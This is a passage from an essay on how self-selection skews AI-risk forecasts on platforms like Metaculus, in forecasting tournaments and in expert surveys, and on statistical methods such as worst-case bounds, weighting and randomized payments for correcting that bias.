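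It is much weaker evidence that the contest changed anyone's mind. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and an entry could win by clarifying an idea without changing their estimates. The announcement of the winners did not include the judges' probabilities before and after reading. An earlier prize would have produced such a record. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered up to $1.5 million for essays that moved its estimates far enough in either direction, but FTX collapsed before the fund awarded anything.

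The AI Worldviews Contest also paid for much less work than Sempere's colleague had in mind. The prize money came to less than $2,250 per entry, which might cover a few weeks of someone's time but not years of developing the case against AI risk. At least one winning essay, the one about interest rates, was public before the contest opened. A prize of this size is therefore better at bringing out and publicizing existing arguments than at creating new ones. Skeptics who dismissed the subject early are also the least likely to hear about the prize, because they are the least likely to read the sites that advertise it.

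## Who takes part in AI forecasting

Skeptics who would never spend weeks on a contest essay might still take part in forecasting platforms and panels, which require little more than entering a probability. But people choose which questions to answer, and those who answer questions about human extinction may think differently from those who skip them. The resulting figures can still seem more objective than opinions on a forum because most platforms and panels score forecasts.

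### How a platform turns forecasts into one number

Metaculus is a large forecasting website where anyone can sign up and say how likely an event is, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. Users suggest questions, moderators choose and edit them, and forecasters pick which ones to answer. Forecasters can change or withdraw a forecast until the question closes. Metaculus combines the current forecasts into a "Community Prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. When the outcome is clear, Metaculus scores everyone who made a forecast.

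To explain withdrawals, Metaculus gives the example of three people who answer the same question. Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. If Bailey withdraws, the Community Prediction drops to 50%, halfway between the other two, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Recency weighting can let forecasters who keep returning outweigh a larger number who don't. Suppose 50 people forecast a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and never returned, while 40 others forecast 10% and update every month. The unweighted median would be 1%. If a recent forecast counts one and a half times as much as an old one, the 40 have a combined weight of 60 against 50, and the median becomes 10%. This weighting makes sense for an election, because old forecasts miss recent news, but on a question about 2100 it mostly gives extra influence to people who find the subject absorbing.

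Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second figure that gave more weight to users with better track records. On questions that resolved in 2021, this figure had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Weighting by track record therefore made almost no difference to accuracy on these questions, and it can't make up for missing people, because someone who skips a question has no forecast to weight.

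Metaculus says individual errors tend to cancel out, "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". That condition may not hold for questions about AI risk. One of the site's two founders, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other technologies. The site lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. It probably attracts more people who already worry about AI than a sports site would.

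### Sixty forecasters who never open the question

Suppose 100 users forecast the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their median is 5%. Another 60 users find the idea absurd and would say 0.1%, but they never open the question. If they had answered, theirs would be the lowest 60 of 160 forecasts. The median would fall between the 80th and 81st lowest, which are the 20th and 21st lowest of the original 100. It would therefore drop from 5% to the original group's 20th percentile.

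How far the number falls depends on how the original answers are spread. Say 10 people answered 0.5%, 15 answered 1%, 20 answered 2%, 25 answered 5%, 20 answered 10% and 10 answered 40%. The missing people could also be more worried than those who answered, so the last column shows the result if they had all answered 50%.

| Missing people added | Median if they would say 0.1% | Median if they would say 50% |
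|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 2% | 5% |
| 60 | 1% | 10% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 40% |

Unless the platform reports abstentions, its users see 5% in every case.

An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the Metaculus estimate of the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026. Like the 5% in the example, that number reflects the views of the people who chose to answer.

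### Bets that nobody can collect

Prediction markets have a built-in way to correct for missing participants. Traders buy and sell shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies a chance of about 5%. If skeptics have stayed away and the price is too high, they can make money by betting against the event. That profit attracts them to the market, and a few well-funded traders may be enough to correct the price.

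This remedy fails for human extinction because traders on both sides have little financial reason to correct the price. A "yes" share pays out only if everyone is dead, so nobody has a financial reason to hold one until the end, however likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks a "yes" price of 5 cents is too high can buy a "no" share for 95 cents and receive $1 in 2100, but that return is about 0.07% a year, far less than a savings account normally pays. A trader might still buy "yes" shares to bet that other people will become more worried and pay more for them later.

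Scoring doesn't correct this distortion either. A Metaculus user who believes the chance of human extinction is 20% and says so will lose some points if humanity survives. A user who says 0% would lose none, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if humanity went extinct. Users who care only about points should therefore give very low answers. This lowers the aggregate, while the absence of bored or scornful skeptics raises it, and we don't know which effect is larger.

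A good general forecasting record doesn't show that forecasts about AI risk are accurate. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and a study of resolved questions can't include human extinction.

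### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to give people a reason to forecast extinction carefully. It lasted from June to October and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A later post by the institute swaps these two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the tournament's AI questions.) According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. The institute then merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts.

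The institute paid bonuses for accuracy on short-term questions and for persuasive explanations. For dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses this method in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His team had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that could be settled quickly. People asked to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive.

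However, reciprocal scoring can't correct for who took part. If skeptical experts had stayed away, participants predicting the experts' answer would have scored best by matching the experts who came.

The institute recruited for its tournament by contacting organizations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. In its EA Forum post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, it asked volunteers to begin by answering questions about their own views on existential risk. More than 500 people applied, and analysts picked the experts by their publications and work history. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialized in AI. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters had spent more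 than 200 hours working on existential risk.

Karger calls the experts a "convenience sample" of people who wanted to do a four-month project. A researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is far-fetched would have had little reason to apply. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader argues that superforecasters were already used to forecasting in their free time, but that signing up was a much stranger choice for an expert. The experts who did sign up may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas. The reader suggests recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison.

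**Dropout.** Experts were much more likely than superforecasters to leave:

| | Started | Finished all four stages | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| Total | 169 | 111 | 34% |

The share of participants who were superforecasters rose from 53% to 65%. A single median for everyone would probably have moved toward the superforecasters' view even if nobody had changed their mind. The institute avoids this problem by reporting the two groups separately.

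Karger thinks that dropout was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds but did little harm to the overall forecasts. He says the people who stayed barely changed their forecasts, and those who left probably would not have changed theirs much either. His claim about those who left is a guess, but unlike an ordinary survey, the tournament had already collected a forecast from everyone who left after the first stage, so the institute knows what many of the missing people thought.

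**Results.** Extinction from AI meant that AI would reduce the population to below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that it would kill more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar give the median forecasts:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
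| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

(In the interview, Karger at one point gives 1% and 6% as the AI figures. Those are the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause.)

A follow-up survey after the tournament gave a rare chance to measure selection, because the institute already had forecasts from the people who didn't answer. In the tournament, the 78 superforecasters who later answered had given a median probability of 0.225% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all 88. The 21 AI experts who answered had a median of 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. On balance, the people who skipped the survey were more worried. The groups are small, but losing ten of the 88 superforecasters cut their median by about two-fifths.

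The institute said in its announcement that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues suggest that people mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no outcome would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, consistent with the false consensus effect.

The format may have made it harder for people to change their minds. Karger and colleagues note that forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and that people revise their views more easily when they haven't committed to them in public. Participants who commented on the announcement also said that effort faded over time. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback.

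The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of experts it was 0.24%. These people may not be the most reliable forecasters, though. The top fifth of experts was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage over experts came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

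### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Karger concluded from the dropout rate that it was better to send experts surveys than to ask them to debate for months. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and should run for three years, sends monthly surveys to people the institute describes as top AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

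The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This group is broader than the tournament's AI experts and much less dependent on people who work on existential risk. But the institute's choice of categories affects the result. The median counts each expert equally, and think-tank staff make up 35% of the experts and computer scientists 23%, so it does not represent the view of AI researchers.

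Surveys are easier to finish than debates, but a monthly panel gives members many chances to leave. If 97% of its worried members and 94% of its skeptics stay from each month to the next, 69% of the worried and 48% of the skeptics remain after a year, a selection ratio of about 1.5. After three years the ratio is about 3, even though the monthly retention rates differ by only three percentage points.

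When people leave a panel, the resulting shift in its forecasts can also look like a change of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that in June 2026 the panel repeated a question from its first wave for the first time, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The safest comparison uses only the people who answered both times.

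In the panel's ninth and newest wave, experts gave an AI-related catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 0.35% and 5%. The lower figure for 2050 could reflect the panel's broader membership, a different definition of catastrophe or a real change of opinion. A single median also doesn't show how much the members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

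A forecast about a group's opinion is easy to mistake for a forecast about the world, as happened with one early LEAP result. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". The average expert said 23% for "rapid", which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The percentage would also change if skeptics left the panel before 2030, even if AI developed in the same way.

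In September 2026 the institute also launched a dashboard on which AI models estimate catastrophic risks. The models answer every question the institute puts to them, but they learned about AI risk partly from text by people who chose to write about it, so they may reproduce the same self-selection. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds. That uncertainty applies especially to human extinction, which is very unlike a traditional forecasting question.

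### Who was right about AI progress

Some forecasts about AI have come due, so we can check which groups were more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

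| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd, who was "more bullish than most": 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
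| AI solving an open math problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, now released. It is also the clearest case of a large sample of experts being wrong, since the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was off by almost 30 years. LEAP's experts did better but were still too cautious. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040.

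Todd's comparison has limits. He is a LEAP panelist who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to compare. Many of the results also depend on one trend, faster AI progress since 2024, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than half a dozen. Not every forecast was too low, either. Todd's own revenue forecast may turn out too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

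The 2022 tournament's results on AI fit the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Four of them were about AI's scores on tests of math, general knowledge and reading, and the date of its first gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI achieved in July 2025, the probabilities were 2.3% and 8.6%.

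Experts in other fields also expected fast progress, but they were wrong. Superforecasters predicted that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen from renewable electricity. People who choose to work on a technology may expect more from it than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is surprisingly fast and less accurate when it is slow. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

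### Representative panels and accurate ones

A panel that represents the whole field can still forecast less accurately than one that doesn't. Suppose 600 of 1,000 researchers expect AI to score 40% on a test, and the other 400 expect 80%. If everyone answers, the median forecast is 40%. If only 10% of the first group and 30% of the second answer, there are 60 low forecasts and 120 high ones, so the median is 80%. This smaller panel badly misrepresents the field, but its median is closer to the result than the full field's if AI scores 90%, and further from it if AI scores 45%.

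Organizers who want accurate forecasts choose forecasters deliberately. The Good Judgment Project won a US government forecasting competition partly by recruiting and keeping better forecasters, which accounted for roughly a tenth of its advantage, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). Its members were not typical of the public. In the 2022 tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored far below the typical participant, at about the third percentile.

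Self-selection improves accuracy only when the people who take part know more than those who don't, or happen to err in a useful direction. Even a very accurate panel can't show what the field believes. Finding out whether AI researchers agree requires a representative sample, including the researchers who are wrong.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

AI experts' better record of forecasting AI progress is only weak support for their higher estimates of extinction risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their long-term forecasts, it found almost no correlation between accuracy and forecasts of any kind of risk.

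Forecasting a catastrophe also requires judgments that can't be checked with a test score, such as whether people will keep control of AI systems and whether an AI that escaped control could kill everyone. The two sides in the institute's adversarial collaboration both expected very powerful AI by 2100 but still disagreed enormously about the risk of extinction. Superforecasters who answered the tournament's follow-up survey had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and they raised it to 1% when asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Experts went from 2% to 6%. So if superforecasters accepted that they had expected AI to progress far too slowly, their estimate would rise about fourfold but would still be half the experts' original estimate.

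One commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in a 2023 forecasting contest run by Scott Alexander, including Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that the sample was very small.

Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about extinction risk either. Superforecasters gave a 99.62% probability that AI will not have caused human extinction by then, and AI experts gave 97%. If it hasn't, that result will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03. A coin landing heads would favor someone who had put the chance of heads at 50.7% over someone who had put it at 49.3% by about the same factor.

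## How surveys and forecasts can be corrected

Every correction for missing people depends on an assumption about what they would have said. Stronger assumptions give narrower estimates but are more likely to be wrong.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski calculates worst-case bounds by filling in every missing answer with the lowest possible value, then with the highest. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the people invited answered, and 38% of those gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is 5.7% of everyone invited (0.15 × 38%). The true share among everyone invited is therefore between 5.7%, if none of the missing 85% would have said 10% or more, and 90.7%, if all of them would have.

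The gap between the bounds always equals the share of people missing, so a bigger survey with the same response rate would not narrow it. The bounds also cover only people who received an invitation. If the authors AI Impacts couldn't reach also count as missing, the range is 5% to 92%.

A median has no useful bounds unless more than half the group answers. With 85% missing, the true median could be anything from 0% to 100%. The bounds are much more useful for small forecasting panels. If 100 of 160 members answer a question, the median of all 160 must lie between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the 100 answers. In the earlier example of a platform where 60 users never opened the extinction question, that range is 1% to 10%. If 95% of a panel answers, the true median lies between about the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the answers, which will often be the same round number.

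An analyst can tighten the bounds by assuming that nonrespondents are, on average, no more worried than respondents, which many critics of the AI Impacts survey would accept. The upper bound then falls from 91% to 38%. But the assumption could be false, since people educated in Asia responded less often and gave higher probabilities of extinction.

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) tested corrections like these in a case where they knew the true figures. Statistics Norway had invited a random sample of adults to take a survey about how the Covid lockdown of March 2020 affected their work. It then linked the sample to government records, which also covered the people who did not answer. Worst-case bounds were wide. Some of the other methods missed the true figures, and a few assumptions that seemed weak led to badly wrong conclusions.

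### Tipping-point analysis

Worst-case bounds treat absurd possibilities as seriously as likely ones. For the true share to be 6%, worried researchers would have to be about 10 times as likely to answer as the rest. For it to be 91%, the rest would have to be about 16 times as likely to answer as the worried. Using the selection-ratio formula, an analyst can set a less extreme limit and see what range remains:

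| How much likelier one side could be to answer | True share giving an extremely bad outcome at least 10% |
|---|---|
| No limit | 6–91% |
| Up to 3 times, in either direction | 17–65% |
| Up to 2 times | 23–55% |
| Up to 1.5 times | 29–48% |
| Equally likely | 38% |

A tipping-point analysis works backward from a claim to find the selection ratio at which the claim becomes false. This ratio is the odds among respondents divided by the odds in the claim. When 38% of respondents give 10% or more, the odds among respondents are 0.38 ÷ 0.62, or 0.61. The claim that at least a quarter of the field gives 10% or more corresponds to odds of 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. Dividing 0.61 by 0.33 gives 1.8, so the claim is false if worried people were more than 1.8 times as likely to answer as skeptics. The claim that at least a tenth of the field does so holds for any ratio up to 5.5. The claim that most of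 the field does so is true only if skeptics were at least 1.6 times as likely to answer as worried people.

The method takes little work, and anyone can apply it to a published result. However, the survey contains no information about the ratio, so someone has to judge which values are plausible. Paul Christiano based his limit of about 1.5 on the gaps in response rates between demographic groups, but people's opinions of the subject could affect response rates more than their job or age does, or less. An analyst who wants to defend a result can also choose a small limit. It is safer to publish the tipping ratio and let readers decide whether a ratio that large is believable.

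### Weighting by known traits

Weighting uses traits that the pollster knows for the whole field, such as employer or region. If a group makes up 20% of the field but 10% of the replies, each of its replies counts double. The method assumes that, within each group, the people who answered hold the same views as those who did not.

In 2023, people who worked in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher. If they make up a quarter of the field, they would make up about 15% of respondents, and weighting would count each of their replies 1.64 times and everyone else's 0.88 times. This large adjustment would still leave the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, because Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% in both industry and academia. In each sector, at least half the respondents said 5% or more and at least half said 5% or less, so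 the same is true of any weighted mixture of the two.

Weighting by region would not change the median for this question either, since it was 5% among people educated in Asia, in North America and elsewhere. Weighting would change some other results slightly. For example, the median industry researcher gave an "on balance good" outcome a 30% chance, compared with 25% for the median academic. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* wanted AI Impacts to try weighting but expected the effect to be small.

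Weighting can't correct for data missing not at random. Suppose that in both industry and academia, 29% of researchers give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, and that these researchers are 1.5 times as likely to answer the survey as their colleagues. The survey will show 38% in each sector, so any weighting of the two sectors will also give 38%.

Weighting replies to match each group's share of the field can increase the error. Suppose a field has 500 academics and 500 people in industry, and 40% of each group are worried about AI risk. A fifth of the academics reply whatever their opinion, which gives 40 worried replies out of 100. People in industry are busier, and the worried ones are more likely to make time for the survey, so 12% of the worried and 2% of the skeptics reply. That gives 24 worried replies out of 30. Without weighting, 64 of the 130 respondents are worried,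 or 49%. With weighting, the two groups count equally, and the estimate rises to 60%. The error more than doubles, from 9 to 20 percentage points, because weighting gives more influence to the group whose replies are less representative.

Dutz and colleagues found something similar in Norway. Adjusting for a long list of known characteristics did little to close the gap between participants and nonparticipants, and some widely used weighting methods made the bias worse.

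### Following up a random few

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed taking a random sample of the people who had not answered a survey and trying much harder to reach them. The method doesn't require a theory of why people stayed silent, but nearly everyone in the second sample has to reply.

In the opening example, 180 of 1,000 researchers answered and 120 of them were worried. Suppose the pollster picks 82 of the 820 nonrespondents at random and persuades all of them to take part. About 28 will be worried. Each of the 82 stands for ten nonrespondents, so the pollster estimates that 280 of the missing people are worried. Adding the original 120 gives 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, which is correct. The margin of error is about eight points, but these 82 interviews correct the estimate far better than another 10,000 emails would.

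If instead 21 of the 28 worried people take part in the follow-up but only 27 of the 54 skeptics do, the estimate is 48%, which still removes most of the original 27-point error. The worst-case bounds also narrow, from 12–94% to 33–67% before allowing for chance, because the people who remain silent now represent only 340 of the 1,000.

When Müller and Bostrom tried this, only three of the 28 people they pressed answered, so the method largely failed. AI Impacts could afford a more serious attempt. About 15,700 people did not answer its 2023 survey. If it offered 400 of them $300 each and 60% accepted, it would pay $72,000, less than the roughly $100,000 it describes spending on payments. The worst-case range would narrow from 85 points to 34. Nobody knows whether 60% of reluctant AI researchers would accept any plausible sum, and industry researchers may be too well paid to care about $300.

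Lilly proposed offering $100 each to 4,000 people. A reply in the forum discussion estimated that this would cost about $120,000 if the response rate doubled to 30%. That would still leave a worst-case range of 70 points. Spending the money on a few hundred people who had already declined would reveal more about why the answers might be biased.

### Comparing early and late respondents

A pollster who can't afford a follow-up can compare early replies with late ones. People who answer only after several reminders nearly became nonrespondents, so they may resemble the people who never answered. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) gives a formal correction that extrapolates the difference between early and late respondents to people who never responded. It doesn't require random assignment or background data on everyone invited.

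The result depends heavily on how far the analyst extends the difference between early and late respondents. Suppose that 100 of the 180 respondents in the opening example replied after the first email, and 72 of them were worried. The other 80 replied after a reminder, and 48 of them (60%) were worried. If the 820 nonrespondents are like the late respondents, 60% of them are worried and the estimate for the field is 61%.

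If the decline continues instead, the estimate for the field is 12%. When all 1,000 researchers are ranked by how readily they would reply, the early respondents are the top 10% and the late ones the next 8%. The worried share falls by 12 points over the nine percentiles between the middles of these two groups. The middle of the remaining 82% is another 45 percentiles away, so at the same rate the worried share there would reach zero. Both calculations use the same replies, and the true figure is 40%.

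Late respondents may also be a poor guide to people who never respond. In the Norwegian survey, Dutz and colleagues found evidence of two types of nonparticipant: "passive" ones, who never saw the invitation and might have answered if they had, and "active" ones, who saw it but declined because the payment was too low. The two types differed from participants in opposite directions on work and earnings. Reminders mostly bring in the passive type, so a correction based on comparing early and late respondents can go in the wrong direction for people who refused.

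Reminders might reach researchers who overlooked an invitation to an AI survey, and who may well share the average respondent's views, but they won't persuade researchers who object to forecasting. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, reminders raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%, so roughly half the respondents answered only after a reminder. Comparing their answers with those of earlier respondents would be an easy check for nonresponse bias, but even if the answers matched, that would show little about the people who refused.

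### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman published a model in 1979 that estimates selection and opinion together. It supposes that each person has an unseen readiness to reply and answers the survey if that readiness is high enough. Readiness and opinion can be correlated. If both follow bell curves, then:

respondents' mean = true mean + c × λ

Here c measures how strongly opinion rises with readiness to reply. It is positive if worried people are keener to take part and zero if opinion makes no difference to taking part. The number λ depends only on the response rate and shrinks as more people answer, from 1.55 when 15% answer to 1.27 when 25% do.

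With a single response rate, the pollster has one equation and two unknowns, the true mean and c. The pollster can get a second equation by using something that changes whether people respond but is unrelated to their opinions. Suppose a random half of a survey's invitations offer money. In the unpaid half, 15% reply and their mean estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 12%. In the paid half, 25% reply and the mean is 11%. Solving the two equations gives a c of 3.5 and a true mean of 6.5%.

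That estimate is sensitive to small changes in the data because the model extrapolates from a quarter of the field to all of it. If the paid group's mean had been 11.5% instead of 11%, the estimate of the true mean would be 9.3%, a change of almost three points.

The bell-curve assumption is also implausible for AI risk, because people's answers cluster at round numbers and many are exactly zero. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance. Without a variable that affects whether people respond but not what they think, the model's estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve. Sector, region and seniority are poor choices for this variable, since each could easily be related to opinions about AI. In the Norwegian data, selection models and the other existing methods gave results too wide to be useful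 or far from the truth.

### Randomized payment

Randomly varying the payment provides the variable Heckman's model requires, one that affects whether people respond but not their opinions. It also allows a simpler test that needs no model. Two random halves of a field hold the same opinions on average. If the better-paid half responds more often and gives different answers, the people drawn in by the extra money must differ from those who would have answered anyway, so who responds is affecting the results.

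Comparing the paid and unpaid halves of a sample can miss bias. Suppose 40% of the people invited are worried and the rest are skeptics. Without payment, 30% of the worried and 10% of the skeptics answer, and payment raises these rates to 45% and 15%. In both halves 67% of respondents are worried, so the test detects no bias. It detects bias only when payment changes the ratio of the two groups' response rates.

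In Norway, Dutz and colleagues found large differences between the answers of people offered different payments, even after adjusting for known traits. Higher payments raised the response rate but also increased the bias, because the extra participants were even less like the nonparticipants than the original ones were. The Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, a research center that advises on field experiments, had told researchers that low response rates meant a greater risk of bias, but it changed its guidance in response to the study.

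Dutz and colleagues then built a model that used both the random payments and the timing of reminders to treat refusing and not noticing as separate reasons for nonresponse. Its estimates were closer to the truth than those of the older methods. They tested the model on the same survey they used to develop it, so it still needs to be tested on others.

In a 2023 pilot, AI Impacts ran a small experiment on paying survey respondents. It put its 20,066 addresses in random order, offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003, and wrote to both groups on October 11. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Four days later, AI Impacts decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group, so only replies from those four days allow a clean comparison.

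Neither the January 2024 preprint nor AI Impacts' page about the survey gives the two groups' response rates or compares their answers. Tom Adamczewski's report, introduced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, reanalyzes the survey data. Its open-source code would be a good starting point, provided the data record which group each person was in and when they replied.

The comparison could detect only a very large bias. Suppose 100 people in the unpaid group and 140 in the paid group answered in those four days. The difference between the two groups in the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If AI Impacts had split all its working addresses in half, and 10% of the unpaid group and 15% of the paid group had answered, the margin would have been about four points.

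**Higher payments.** We can learn little from the $100 offer that Grace tried in 2022, because she didn't say how many people received it or how their answers compared with other people's. In October 2025, AI Impacts said it could still pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. Grace and colleagues report that the payment service could not reward some participants, and that people in some countries could only choose a donation to charity. An experiment would therefore have to compare payments within each country.

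### Designing surveys that miss fewer people

**Hiding the topic.** A vague invitation prevents people from declining because of the subject, and it lets the pollster count those who quit once they see it. If the invitation mentions extinction, the pollster can't distinguish people who delete it because of the topic from people who are on vacation. If it mentions only "the future of AI progress," the pollster can count the people who open the survey and leave on the page that mentions extinction, then calculate how much they could have changed the result. A vague invitation doesn't help with people who recognize the survey or dislike forecasting of any kind.

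Paying a fixed panel to answer every question avoids the self-selection found on forecasting platforms, where people choose their own questions. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that choice can matter. It asked experts to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. The top-ranked area, on how abilities emerge as AI systems grow, scored a perfect 5 for importance, but only three people rated it. The researchers had invited mainly people who had written key publications in these areas, so many raters were probably judging their own specialty.

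Specialists know the most about their area, so it makes sense to ask them whether a project in it is feasible, but less sense to ask only them whether the area is important. Having all 53 respondents rate every area, however, would have produced many uninformed ratings and required a very long questionnaire.

Skeptics may never join a fixed panel. Organizers can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of the field, describing the panel as covering AI in general, and introducing questions about catastrophe only after people have joined. In 2022, the AI Impacts team tried a different kind of panel: it wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the one by Zhang and colleagues, and gave them the questions they had answered before. This is a good way to find out whether people have changed their minds, but any bias in who answered in 2016 carries over.

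**An option to reject the question.** The 2023 AI Impacts survey required participants to answer its question about extremely bad outcomes before they could continue. This prevented item nonresponse, but people who thought the question was meaningless had to make up a number or quit. A 0% answer might mean that the person considers catastrophe impossible, thinks the chance is too small to be worth entering, or objects to the exercise. Offering "I don't know" and "I don't accept the premise of this question" as separate answers would distinguish these cases.

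Suppose 100 people answer such a question. Sixty give a probability, 15 say they don't know, and 25 reject the premise. If 35 of the 60 say 5% or more, they make up 58% of those who gave a number but only 35% of everyone. If the 25 rejections are counted as very low probabilities and the "don't know" answers are left out, the median falls to about the 30th percentile of the 60 stated probabilities. A pollster should report the results both with and without this adjustment, since rejecting a question isn't the same as answering 0%.

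Some people will choose the extra options to save time, and the results will no longer be comparable with those of earlier editions. Giving the options to a random half of the sample would show how much they change the answers while keeping the other half comparable. The options would also reduce the need for list experiments, which can reveal views that people would rather not state, among respondents who merely dislike the question.

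Forecasting platforms could record how many active users opened a question and left without answering. They could also offer to pay a random sample of their users to answer each important question, and publish the median of those answers next to the ordinary median. A large gap between the two medians would be direct evidence of self-selection, at least among the platform's own users.

### What a report of expert opinion should disclose

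Readers can apply most of these corrections themselves if a report gives the right numbers, but many reports don't. Dutz and colleagues reviewed survey-based papers published in five leading economics journals between 2015 and 2020 and found that nearly half did not discuss nonresponse bias. The AI Impacts preprint does discuss it, but lilly complained that the response rate first appeared around page 20. The abstract of the peer-reviewed version by Grace and colleagues gives the number of replies but not the response rate.

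A good report would include at least the following, illustrated here with the question about extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 survey:

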